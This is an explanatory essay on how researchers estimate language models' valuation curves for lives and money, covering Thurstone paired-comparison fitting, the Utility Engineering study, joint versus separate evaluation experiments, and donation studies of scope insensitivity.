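Researchers can avoid the rating scale by asking for choices. If a person chooses to save 1,000 people over 10, we don't need to know how they use numbers between 0 and 100 to see which rescue they prefer. But the choice doesn't show how much more they value the larger rescue. A person whose exponent is 0.01 will choose the same rescue as a person whose exponent is 1. Any numbers that put the outcomes in the right order fit such choices equally well, so the values of three outcomes could be 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 100 and 10,000.

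Researchers usually estimate the distances between options, as well as their order, from how consistently someone chooses. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that the felt value of a thing varies from moment to moment around an average, and that a person chooses whichever option feels better at the time. The person will then sometimes pick one option and sometimes the other if their average values are close, but will nearly always pick the better one if the averages are far apart. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) explains how to turn choices into scores in this way, for example to compare the quality of images or web search results.

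Thurstone's model gives each outcome a mean value μ and a spread σ, and assumes that the variation follows a bell curve. If the values of x and y vary independently, the probability that someone chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance into a probability. A distance of 0 gives 50%. The fitted utility of an outcome is the value of μ that, together with all the others, best predicts the observed choices.

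In the simplest version, every outcome has the same spread, so we can choose the unit that makes the denominator 1 and read each distance directly from a choice share.

| Share of choices for x over y | Distance μx − μy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 69% | 0.5 |
| 84% | 1.0 |
| 93% | 1.5 |
| 98% | 2.1 |
| 99.9% | 3.1 |
| 100% | no finite value |

Suppose a language model repeatedly chooses between two of three outcomes: an endangered species recovers, 10 people are rescued, or 1,000 people are rescued. It picks rescuing 10 people over the species 69% of the time, and rescuing 1,000 over the species 93% of the time. If we set the utility of the species' recovery to 0, the fitted utilities are 0.5 for rescuing 10 people and 1.5 for rescuing 1,000. Given that difference of 1.0, the model should pick the larger rescue 84% of the time when it chooses between the two rescues directly. If it does, one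 set of utilities describes all three comparisons.

The zero point was arbitrary. If we had put the species at 10, the rescues would be at 10.5 and 11.5, and every predicted choice would be the same. The ratio of two fitted utilities is therefore meaningless, and we can't use it to calculate an exponent. We can still compare differences between utilities, for example to check whether going from 100 to 1,000 lives adds less than going from 10 to 100.

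### When the larger number always wins

A language model that can read numbers will probably choose 1,000 lives over 10 every time, and the table gives no finite distance for such a choice. Winsteps' *Paired comparisons of objects*, a statistical software guide, says that this problem is frequent and that an almost perfect order in the choices can make the fitted scale unrealistically long or leave the software unable to place some items. WordDisk's *Thurstone scale* quotes older advice to disregard comparisons in which one side wins more than 98% of the time. Following that advice could mean disregarding nearly every direct comparison between numbers of lives.

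Asking a few more times doesn't help much. A model with a 90% probability of choosing one outcome, which corresponds to a distance of 1.3, has a 35% chance of choosing it in all ten of ten trials. Ten unanimous choices are therefore compatible with a distance of 1.3, 3 or 30.

The choices also measure how easily the model confuses two outcomes, which isn't quite the same as how close they are in value. A model might always pick 1,001 lives over 1,000 because the comparison is easy. The method would then place them far apart, though the larger rescue saves only one more person. The same model might choose inconsistently between curing a disease and preventing a war, and the method would place these close together even if the model would give up a great deal for either.

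The species example has a related problem, because the prediction of 84% is wrong if the model always picks 1,000 people over 10. The formula assumes that the values of any two outcomes vary independently, but whatever makes the model's choices between people and wildlife inconsistent should affect both rescues in the same way, so it cancels out when the model compares the rescues with each other. A version with separate spreads can repair this example by assigning nearly all the variation to the species. That repair works badly if the model also chooses inconsistently between rescues and sums of money, yet always prefers more money to less. Rescues and sums of money would then both need small spreads to explain the consistent choices within each kind, and large spreads to explain the inconsistent choices between them.

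Distances therefore have to come from trade-offs against something else, such as another good or a risk. Gambles are the clearest case. In the earlier example, a model chooses between surely rescuing 100 people and having an even chance of rescuing 1,000 or nobody. If it weighs each outcome by its probability and its valuation curve is a power curve, it should take the gamble when its exponent is above about 0.30 and refuse when its exponent is below that. We can then learn something about curvature even if the model makes the same choice every time. But a model might also refuse because it dislikes risk, and its choice would look the same.

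### How *Utility Engineering* fits utilities

The most influential use of Thurstone's model on language models is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by researchers at the Center for AI Safety. They gave 23 models, the newest from late 2024, pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of states of the world, ranging from "You receive $10" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt asked which state the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" or "B".

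The researchers put each pair in both orders and generally asked each prompt ten times, with the usual randomness in the model's answers. Using both orders matters because models often favour one letter. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was option A. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always picking A, and averaging over the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split. As evidence, they report that the fitted utilities predict unseen choices much better with this averaging.

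With 500 outcomes there are almost 125,000 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They began with a random set, fitted the Thurstone model, and then favoured pairs whose fitted utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far. Close pairs help measure distances because a model is more likely to give mixed answers on them. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used the same Thurstone model but asked a language model about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each. Each choice share was therefore a multiple of 10%, and a pair with ten identical answers could not show by itself how far apart the two scenarios were, only which one ranked higher.

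Mazeika and colleagues check the fitted utilities by predicting choices they left out of the fitting, and the predictions are more accurate for larger models. The test counts only which outcome is more likely to be chosen. High accuracy therefore shows that the utilities put the outcomes in the right order, but utilities with badly wrong distances between outcomes could score just as well.

Mazeika and colleagues' results on gambles are better evidence about distances. They fitted a utility to each gamble from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. The two were closer in larger models. Such a match would be surprising if the fitted distances reflected only confusion. The paper's example is an even chance of $100 or nothing, so it is unclear how well the match would hold for numbers of lives.

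Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether inconsistent choices measure how far apart two outcomes are in value. They asked seven openly available models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. In nearly all cases, the choices were more inconsistent than a single ordering with random noise could explain. For example, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model often switches between several orderings, each consistent in itself. A 60–40 split could then come from two orderings that strongly disagree, rather than from outcomes that are close in value.

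Their test assumes that the noise is the same for every option. The model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own spread and can account for some of the inconsistencies. It cannot reproduce a loop like the one with the athlete, because it always predicts that the option with the higher mean will be chosen more than half the time. Mazeika and colleagues report that such loops make up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models they tested, so loops may be rare with outcomes as varied as theirs. Neither paper shows how often loops occur among rescues that differ only in the number of lives.

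### The logarithmic curve behind the exchange rates

To compare lives with each other and with other goods, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives saved in a particular country. They fitted a utility to each outcome as before, and then drew a curve for each good through its utilities:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a is how steeply utility rises with quantity, and b is the utility of a single unit. Each good has its own a and b. The curve fitted many goods closely, and the researchers dropped any good whose average squared error was above 0.05.

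On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase adds the same amount, so going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The extra life between 1,000 and 1,001 adds only about a hundredth as much as the one between 10 and 11. The fitted value of a determines how much a tenfold increase is worth, but the curve flattens in the same way for every good. A logarithmic curve is very strongly curved. A power curve, suitably rescaled, approaches a logarithm as its exponent approaches 0, and any power curve with a positive exponent eventually overtakes a logarithmic one.

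Mazeika and colleagues fitted a separate utility to each quantity without assuming a logarithmic shape, then found that a logarithm described the results well. But a power curve with an exponent of 0.05 and an adjustable zero point would look almost the same between 10 and 1,000 lives, so a good fit doesn't show that the curve is logarithmic. Any distortion in the distances between the fitted utilities would also distort the curve. If a model confused 10 with 12 as often as 1,000 with 1,200, its fitted utilities would follow a logarithm even if it valued every life equally. Gustav Fechner used similar reasoning in the nineteenth century to argue that sensation grows with the logarithm of a stimulus.

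An exchange rate is the quantity of one good that has the same utility as a given quantity of another. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same steepness a, but one lies 0.7 higher. If a is 1, one life in the higher country is worth about 2 lives in the other. If a is 0.3, the same gap makes it worth about 10, because it takes many more lives to climb 0.7 along the lower curve. A given gap therefore produces a larger exchange rate when a model's utilities respond less to number. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life, though the meaning of this result is disputed. Interpreting such a figure requires knowing both how steep the two curves are and how far apart they lie.

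Exchange rates have an advantage over distances because outcomes with equal utility remain equal when we apply the same increasing function to every utility. An exchange rate between quantities that the model compared therefore depends only on the order of outcomes and the points of indifference. The logarithm matters more when researchers use it to estimate values between or beyond those quantities.

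All of these utilities come from joint evaluation, because each independent prompt shows two outcomes. But when a model chooses between 10 lives and a car, the prompt gives only one number of lives, so the model has no second rescue to help it judge whether 10 is many or few. Utilities based mainly on such choices could therefore be flatter than those from a list of rescues of different sizes, even though both count as joint evaluation.

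### Comparisons that work in both modes

Comparing a curve from separate ratings with one from fitted utilities would change both the evaluation mode and the kind of answer. The simplest way to avoid this is to keep the same rating scale and vary only whether other options are shown. Erlandsson did this by having people rate projects for four women and six men, both separately and side by side. For a language model, the wording and scale endpoints would stay the same, with or without other rescues in the prompt.

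A difference between the two conditions shows that the mode affects ratings, but not whether it changes the values or only the use of the scale. A third condition could help distinguish these by showing each rescue alongside outcomes that involve no number of lives, such as a new park or a flooded library. If the gap between the ratings for 10 and 1,000 lives widens even then, the model may just be using the scale differently when it rates several things. If the gap widens only when another number of lives is shown, the evaluability account looks more likely.

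Researchers can also use separate ratings to predict choices. They have the model rate each outcome in its own prompt, predict that it will choose the higher-rated outcome of each pair, and count how often it does. This test uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't matter if the model rates everything between 80 and 84, as long as it treats every outcome the same way. However, if the pairs consist only of rescues, the test can't distinguish a nearly flat curve from a steep one, because both rank 1,000 lives above 10. On a whole-number scale, many rescues will also tie and give no prediction.

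If the test includes other goods, it can detect a curve that is too flat. Suppose a model separately rates rescuing 10 people at 80, rescuing 1,000 at 84, and restoring a large forest at 86. Based on these ratings, it should choose the forest over either rescue. If it chooses the forest over rescuing 10 people but chooses rescuing 1,000 people over the forest, its separate ratings reflect the number of lives less than its choices do.

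One can also find the number of lives that the model treats as equal to a fixed good. In separate evaluation, this is the number at which a rescue gets the same rating as the forest. In joint evaluation, it is the number at which the model chooses each option half the time, averaged over both orders. If the result is 5,000 lives in one mode and 50 in the other, the gap is measured in lives, so there is no need to decide what a rating point is worth. But if the rating curve is nearly flat, the estimate from separate evaluation will be very imprecise. If ratings rise by only 2 points for each tenfold increase in lives, an error of 2 points changes the estimate by a factor of ten.

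A single match gives only one point on the valuation curve, so measuring curvature requires matches with several amounts of the other good. If 100 lives are worth one forest and 10,000 lives are worth two, the exponent for lives is about 0.15, provided that two forests are worth twice as much as one. The other good should also be easy to judge alone. Otherwise its value may change between joint and separate evaluation, which would change the matching number of lives even if the model valued lives the same way in both.

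## Experiments that vary whether a language model sees other outcomes

Researchers have compared joint and separate evaluation in language models directly, but with money rather than lives. An early, informal forum post, *Does Chat-GPT display ‘Scope Insensitivity’?*, asked gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, what percentage of revenue a company might reasonably spend on a problem that made X% of its employees lose a day of work a week. The model gave the same answer for every X above 25% when each question had its own chat, but its answers rose with X when all the questions shared one chat.

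The model's answers stayed insensitive to X when the author let it reason first or asked it to write out its reasoning. They also hardly changed when the affected employees could not work at all, instead of losing one day a week.

The rise in the shared chat is harder to interpret. The author typed those questions into a browser in increasing order of X, but asked the separate questions through a spreadsheet plugin. The model may have compared the sizes of the problems, or it may just have raised its answer each time because the numbers kept increasing. A random order would have helped to distinguish these explanations, because a model that only continues a trend would go wrong when the next number was smaller.

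### Feelings about winning and losing money

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, ran a much more careful comparison. They told a model that it was about to pick one of two shapes, with a 50% chance of winning a stated sum and otherwise nothing, and asked how it would feel if it won. The model answered with a number from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). Other prompts asked about losing the sum. With 20 amounts, from £0.20 to £12, there were 40 outcomes. Marks and Vollberg do not take the ratings as evidence that a model feels anything.

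They varied what else the model could see when it gave a rating:

- **Independent prompts:** each outcome had a prompt of its own.
- **Earlier ratings in view:** the prompt asked about one outcome, but began with a record of the questions the model had already answered and the answers it gave.
- **One list:** a single prompt listed all 40 outcomes, and the model returned a numbered list of ratings.

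Marks and Vollberg tested two models in all three conditions, GPT-5 nano (a small OpenAI model) and Kimi K2.5 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI). They ran each model 30 times per condition, varied the order of the questions between runs, and fitted separate power curves to the ratings of gains and losses. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their fits.

| Model and condition | Exponent, gains | Exponent, losses | Rating for winning £0.20 | Rating for winning £12 |
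|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, independent prompts | 0.20 | 0.17 | 13 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.5, earlier ratings in view | 0.56 | 0.53 | 4 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5, one list | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1 | 50 |
| GPT-5 nano, independent prompts | 0.16 | 0.17 | 21 | 40 |
| GPT-5 nano, earlier ratings in view | 0.34 | 0.45 | 12 | 48 |
| GPT-5 nano, one list | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.3 | 18 |

£12 is 60 times as much as £0.20. In independent prompts, Kimi rated winning £12 a little over twice as high as winning £0.20, so its valuation was strongly curved. In the list, it rated winning £12 about 50 times as high, which is almost proportional to the amounts.

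The list prompt told the model to treat each trial as a separate, independent scenario, but the ratings still became nearly proportional. So, at least for these two models, asking for independent judgments within a list does not reproduce separate evaluation.

Runs in the middle condition, where the model could see its earlier ratings, varied a lot. Some gave nearly straight lines, while others jumped to a high rating for small sums and then barely rose. This may be because the first rating in a run is in effect a separate evaluation, which then constrains the later ones. If the model starts by giving £1 a rating of 18, a proportional rating for £12 would be 216, which the scale doesn't allow. A run that happened to start with a low rating would have more room to increase its ratings in proportion to the sums.

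Marks and Vollberg repeated the experiment with a different story, in which the model was browsing a trading app, noticed that a stock had gone up or down by some percentage, and couldn't remember whether it owned the stock. The model then rated how it would feel on finding out that it did. The exponents were 0.26–0.43 in independent prompts, 0.52–0.68 with earlier ratings in view, and 0.98–0.99 in one list. The order of the three conditions was the same for both models and both stories. Because all 30 runs of a model use the same weights, the narrow margins of error show only that the result is repeatable for these two models, not that it holds for others.

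### One amount at a time

Seven more models rated the gambling outcomes, but only in independent prompts. They also chose between gambles and sure amounts. The table gives the exponents for all nine models and shows how often each took the gamble when it was worth more on average than the sure amount, and when it was worth less.

| Model | Exponent, gains | Exponent, losses | Took gambles worth more | Took gambles worth less |
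|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 84% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.35 | 97% | 6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 97% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 73% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.37 | 32% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.01 | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 99% | 3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.16 | 0.17 | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 94% | 10% |

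Every exponent is below 0.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fitted rating is about 24 for winning £0.20 and 27 for winning £12, so it rated the fact of winning and almost ignored the sum. The evaluability account would predict something like this, because winning is easy to recognise as good without a comparison. The prompt made it easier still by stating that the alternative was £0, which means that the independent prompts did include one other outcome.

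Marks and Vollberg also report an exponent of about 0.07 for Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, which has learned only to continue text and has not been trained further to act as an assistant. Its flat curve suggests that models learn the pattern from written text. But this is only one model, it answered a slightly different prompt months earlier, and its provider has since withdrawn it.

When they saw each outcome separately, eight of the nine models rated a gain of £1 more strongly than a loss of £1. The difference was largest for Gemini 3 Flash, which rated large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway to the bottom. People choosing between gambles usually weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi could compare outcomes in a list, GPT-5 nano no longer rated gains more strongly than losses, and Kimi rated losses more strongly than gains.

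### Whether the ratings predict choices

The choices do not fit the curves from independent prompts. If Kimi's exponent of 0.20 governed its choices, it would prefer a certain 40p to an even chance of £12, because its ratings put £12 at 30, which makes the gamble worth 15, and 40p at slightly more than 15. It would turn down nearly every gamble between a gain and nothing. In fact, it took 94% of the gambles that were worth more on average than the sure amount.

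Marks and Vollberg tested this formally by using each run's fitted rating curve to predict its choices. They compared these predictions with those of standard theories that work directly from the amounts of money. Curves from independent prompts correctly predicted 82% of GPT-5 nano's choices and 78% of Kimi's, while the best money-based theory predicted 95% and 93%. In the list condition, GPT-5 nano's curves did about as well as the money-based theories, as expected, because a rating proportional to the amount carries the same information.

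The one exception was Kimi when it could see earlier ratings. Its ratings then predicted its choices clearly better than a money-based theory fitted to all 30 runs together. But a money-based theory fitted to each run separately predicted them better still, so the ratings' advantage may only reflect differences between runs. The evidence that these models base their choices on their stated feelings is weak.

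The choices don't necessarily show what the models value any better than the separate ratings do, because every choice prompt showed a gamble beside a sure amount, which is also a form of joint evaluation. A model can also use simple arithmetic to work out which option is worth more on average, whatever it would say about feelings. The paper gives exponents for choices, from about 0.22 to 0.97 for gains, but these come from gambles that set a gain against a loss at equal odds. A model that weighs gains and losses equally should take such a gamble whenever the gain is larger, whatever its exponent, so the figures are poor evidence about curvature.

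### Answer format and prompt length

The list lets the model compare outcomes, but it also requires 40 short answers at once, and that format alone might lead a model to spread its answers out. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports a similar effect of format in a different task, where models check a piece of writing against several criteria. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accepted more of the criteria when it judged them all in one prompt than when it judged them one by one. A larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

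Marks and Vollberg reply that the condition with earlier ratings in view keeps the original format of one question and one answer. Exponents also rose in that condition, from 0.16–0.20 to 0.34–0.56, so part of the rise occurs without a list. Their reply doesn't account for the rest of the rise, to 0.87–0.98, which could come from the list format, from seeing every outcome before rating any of them, or from both.

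A study of automated grading better separates the effect of format from the effect of comparison. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small, openly available models grade 2,000 items per task, both alone and in random batches of 25. The models judged whether social-media comments were harmful, whether students' short answers were correct, and how many stars a review had given. Putting the same items into different random batches changed 11–22% of the decisions on comments and student answers, although the format and number of items stayed the same. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed far fewer decisions.

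Xie and Alanwar then edited individual prompts to find out what caused the effect. Replacing the texts of the other items changed 9–26% of decisions, and replacing the model's own earlier verdicts changed 7–23%. A model's rating may therefore shift because it compares the outcome with others or because it keeps the new answer consistent with its previous ones. Marks and Vollberg's record of earlier trials contains both the outcomes and the answers, so their experiment can't separate these two influences.

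On the star ratings, which the models could judge accurately, a new batch changed only 2.9–3.9% of decisions. This fits the idea that comparison matters most when an item is hard to judge alone. The grading study makes it more plausible that other outcomes influence a rating. It doesn't show that they make ratings more proportional to the number of lives, because it tested whether verdicts changed, and the comments and student answers being judged were not quantities.

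A weaker objection is that prompts with other outcomes in them are longer, and length might affect a model's answers in some general way. Marks and Vollberg say only that it isn't obvious why length alone would straighten a curve. A stronger reply comes from comparing their prompts. The record of earlier trials repeats the full question each time, at roughly 60 words, while the list uses only a few words for each outcome, so the record is longer than the whole list after half a dozen questions. If length straightened the curves, the condition with earlier ratings in view should have produced the straightest ones, but it didn't. Padding a prompt with irrelevant text would test the effect of length directly.

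### Spreading answers over the scale

Perhaps a model that is shown many outcomes just spreads its ratings over the scale. Two obvious ways of doing this predict different curves. The model could rate the amounts by rank, with each rating one step above the last. £2 is the tenth of the 20 amounts, so it would get about half of the top rating. Or the model could rate the amounts in proportion to their size, so £2 would get a sixth of the rating for £12. The fitted exponents imply the following ratings for £2, as a share of the rating for £12.

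| Condition | Kimi, gains | Kimi, losses | GPT-5 nano, gains | GPT-5 nano, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts | 70% | 74% | 75% | 74% |
| Earlier ratings in view | 37% | 39% | 54% | 45% |
| One list | 18% | 21% | 17% | 17% |

In the list, the models gave £2 close to a sixth of the top rating, far below the roughly half it would have received if they had spread their answers by rank.

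Spreading by rank is harder to rule out when the model can see its earlier ratings, which is also the condition that best answers the objection about format. If a model spaced its ratings of the 20 amounts evenly by rank, a power curve fitted to them would have an exponent of about 0.5. The published exponents for this condition range from 0.34 to 0.56. However, the averages combine very different runs and don't show that any single run worked this way. The individual ratings are public, so someone could check.

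Proportional ratings might also reflect a way of using the scale rather than a judgment of value. Kimi gave about 50 to a gain of £12, so it apparently matched the largest amount to the top of the scale and scaled the others to fit. In 25 of its 30 runs with the list, GPT-5 nano instead gave the amount itself, rounded to a whole number, for example 12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. This left about three quarters of the scale unused, so GPT-5 nano was not stretching the amounts to fill the scale.

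Marks and Vollberg count these ratings as legitimate because they are symmetric and nearly linear. But the model may have copied the numbers, as many people did with 9 and 221, so its exponent of 0.98 is weak evidence that it values money in proportion to the amount. Copying does not explain Kimi's list ratings or the rise when earlier ratings were in view. In that condition, the researchers' automatic check flagged only one copied rating across both stories.

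The upper limit of the scale probably flattened GPT-4o mini's separate ratings, since its fitted rating for winning £1 was already 48 out of 50. But the limit can't explain all the flat curves, because Kimi and GPT-5.2 rated a £12 win at only about 30, which is 20 points below the limit. They may have reserved the top of the scale for sums far larger than £12, which was unnecessary in the list condition.

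As a check, Marks and Vollberg propose repeating the ratings on a wider or unlimited scale, or on one whose ends are tied to particular outcomes, but they did not do this. They point out that the curvature appeared with both stories, but both used the same −50 to 50 scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini graded the same answers differently when only the numerical range of the scale changed. On one set of open-ended tasks, a shifted range lowered its average grade by 7.5 points after conversion to a common scale.

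### Scope in a water-quality survey

Answers in dollars avoid the limits of a rating scale. In their water-quality survey, Alexander and Kling asked each model to advise a four-person household on whether to vote for an improvement at a stated yearly tax. They repeated the question at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 and defined the household's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes. They describe the votes as independent draws, so each vote apparently came from a separate prompt containing one policy and one tax. The survey therefore tests separate evaluation and has no joint condition for comparison.

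Three comparisons tested scope. In the first, a policy that raises all water to a higher standard should be worth at least as much as one that raises it to a lower standard, because it includes everything the other does. In the second, cleaning up the household's own watershed should be worth more than cleaning up a distant one of the same size. In the third, cleaning up a whole region that contains the household's watershed should be worth at least as much as cleaning up that watershed alone.

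Nearly all the answers that Alexander and Kling could score passed the comparisons of standards and of distance. On the regional comparison, the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region below the single watershed in five of eight cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini voted yes at almost any price, so most of their answers gave no usable value.

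The test checked only the direction of the response, so the models could pass it with a small one. The region is about 25 times the size of the local watershed. For one of the improvements, at an income of $75,000, a second way of estimating willingness to pay puts Claude Sonnet 5's at $1,155 a year for the watershed and $1,463 for the region. These figures imply an exponent of about 0.07, and GPT-5.6 Terra's is almost the same. For the other two improvements, Sonnet 5's estimates are slightly lower for the region than for the watershed, but the differences are within the margin of error. The models' curves are nearly as flat as those from the separate ratings of money.

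A household has good reason to care mainly about the water nearby, so a flat response to area is more defensible than a flat response to lives. Respondents to the original survey also offered about the same for the region as for their own watershed. Still, Sonnet 5's answers do not add up well. It offered $462 to improve a single distant watershed. Together with its offer for the local one, that makes $1,617, which is more than it would pay for the entire region. A limited budget could explain some of this. So could the separate prompts, since a model that sees one policy at a time can't make its answers consistent with each other. We can't distinguish these explanations without a joint condition, which the survey lacks.

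When the researchers asked for the highest acceptable tax instead of a vote, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o gave figures more than twice as high if they were allowed to reason first. A comparison of joint and separate evaluation should therefore allow the same amount of reasoning in both.

### Outcomes and models not yet tested

The outcomes in these experiments are small sums of money, stock prices, a company's lost working days, and cleaner rivers, not lives. The money experiment also asked how the model itself would feel, rather than how good it is that strangers survive. The largest amount in that experiment was 60 times the smallest, whereas 1,000 lives is 100 times 10 lives. GPT-5 nano's shortcut of copying the amount as its answer would also fail for 1,000 lives on a scale that stops at 100.

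The experiments also cover few models. Only GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 have rated the same outcomes in all three formats: in independent prompts, with earlier ratings in view, and in one list. Larger models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated money only in independent prompts, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra took only the water survey. The experiments on money, budgets and water did not include Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, newer models that researchers were using by October 2026 (*Not X, but When*, 2026).

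## How language models respond to numbers of victims and lives

Most of the evidence on human victims comes from imaginary donations. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, told 16 language models that they had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any part of it to help children who were starving or seriously ill. The models came from nine organisations, and the newest were from early 2026. In nearly all conditions they had to pick a whole number of dollars from 0 to 5.

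The paper's main subject is the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to give more to one person whose story they know than to a large group they know only through statistics. Three of its ten experiments also concern the number of victims. One varies how many children are in need, another compares a single child with eight, and the third puts a named child and a fund for millions in the same prompt.

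### From one victim to 3 million

In the first of these, each prompt described 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3 million children in Mali who faced severe hunger and might starve. Each prompt gave only one number, so this was separate evaluation. The average gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for 3 million, or by about 14 cents for every tenfold increase in the number of children. If we treat the gifts as amounts of value, the exponent is about −0.02.

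The models gave less as the number of victims rose. Raiyan presents this as psychophysical numbing, in which each additional victim adds less to people's concern than the one before, but numbing in that sense would make gifts rise more slowly, not fall. The statistical argument for numbing is that a logarithmic line fits the gifts better than a straight one, explaining 6% of the variation against 2%. That better fit doesn't support numbing, because the logarithmic line slopes downward. The straight line was also a weak comparison. The five smaller numbers all lie within the first thirtieth of the range from 1 to 3 million, so a straight line can capture little except the difference between 3 million and the rest.

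A smaller gift doesn't show that a model values 3 million lives less than one. The prompts varied how many children were in need, not how many the gift would save, and $5 buys the same amount of food whether 10 children are hungry or 3 million. Someone who valued every life equally would have no reason to give more in the larger crisis, and might give less if they thought a small gift would make no difference there. Their gifts would stay flat or fall as the number of children rose, even though their valuation curve would have an exponent of 1. Caviola and colleagues avoided this problem in their charity experiments by stating how many lives each charity would save.

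The $5 limit may also have hidden increases in some models. In Raiyan's first experiment, which compared a named child with statistics about millions, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the full $5 every time. A larger number can't raise the gift of a model that already gives the maximum. The limit can't by itself explain why the average fell, since $3.29 leaves room for an increase.

The $5 limit on gifts also makes the differences between models hard to interpret. The number of victims explained about a third of the variation in gifts from Llama 3 70B, but none of the variation for IBM's Granite 3.3 8B or Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Raiyan describes the last two as totally neglecting scale. Granite had averaged $5.00 and $4.90 in the two conditions of the first experiment, so its gifts may have failed to rise with the number of victims only because they were already at or near the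 limit. Qwen had averaged $4.29 and $3.40, so it is more likely to be really insensitive to the number.

Another problem is that the single child had a name and an age (Amara, aged 6), while the larger groups had neither, so part of the fall could come from losing these details rather than from adding victims. The size of that part is hard to estimate because, in a separate experiment on single children, adding a child's age to a bare description raised the average gift by 38 cents, but adding her sex, name and home as well brought it back down to $3.27. The name and age probably don't explain the whole fall, because Raiyan describes it as roughly even across the logarithmic scale, and none of the groups from 10 upwards had names.

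Half of the prompts included a comparison to make the number easier to picture, such as that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium. Models gave somewhat more to the two largest groups when they saw such a comparison, but they still gave less as the number grew. The stadium comparison helps a reader picture 100,000 people but not judge whether that is a large number of victims for a famine, so it helps less than knowing the range of distortion ratings helped Hsee's students.

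### One child and eight children

Raiyan's next experiment used the same numbers as one of Kogut and Ritov's, one child and eight. The children were in a medical centre in sub-Saharan Africa, suffering from malnutrition and a treatable illness. Some prompts included no other details about them, and others included their names, ages, looks and favourite activities. Two other versions included only ages, or ages and names. Again, each prompt described either the one child or the eight. The table shows average gifts.

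| Description | One child | Eight children | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal details | $3.33 | $3.13 | −0.03 |
| Full description | $3.598 | $3.594 | 0.00 |

The first row is the cleanest test of number in the paper, because the two prompts have almost the same wording apart from "a child" and "eight children". The models gave 20 cents less to the eight children. As before, the prompts didn't include how many children the gift would save or how much their treatment would cost, so a donor who valued all eight lives equally could give the same $3 in both cases.

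Raiyan calls the second row "perfect quantity neglect". Each version received about 1,000 answers, and the difference between the averages is far from significant (p = .93). However, the averages combine 16 models, some of which may have given more to the eight children while others gave less. Any model that gave $5 in both cases would also have narrowed the gap between the averages. The group prompt described each of the eight children, so it contained several times as much personal detail as the single-child prompt. In the Mali experiment, the single child had more personal detail than the groups, so neither experiment isolates the effect of the number when the victims are identified.

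A full description raised the models' gifts to the single child by 26 cents and their gifts to the group by 46 cents. The models therefore didn't show the large fall that Kogut and Ritov found with identified children, and neither did the people in Majumder and colleagues' replication.

### A named child beside a fund for millions

In the third experiment, some prompts described only a named child, such as Rokia, a 7-year-old from Mali. Others gave only statistics about millions of hungry people in several African countries. In the joint evaluation condition, the prompt described both causes, and the model divided $5 among Rokia, a general fund for the wider crisis, and itself.

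| What the model saw | Gift to the named child | Gift to the statistical victims | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause only | $2.94 | $2.78 | the rest |
| Both causes, one $5 budget | $2.47 | $1.28 | $1.31 |

Models gave more to the child in both separate and joint evaluation, and Raiyan reports that most individual models favoured her in joint evaluation. Presenting the two causes side by side did not reverse the models' preference, although it did reverse that of Kogut and Ritov's students when they had to choose between one child and seven.

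The paper nevertheless concludes that joint evaluation roughly halves the identifiable victim effect. This conclusion depends on an average of $2.85 for the joint condition, about midway between the two separate averages. According to the description of the method, this should be the amount that models gave to the identified child. But the reported division of the budget gives $2.47 for the child and $3.75 for both causes together. The three parts of the $5 budget also add up to $5.06. Raiyan attributes the extra 6 cents to rounding, but rounding three averages to the nearest cent can change their sum by at most 1.5 cents. Some answers may not have added up to $5, or the averages may come from different sets of answers.

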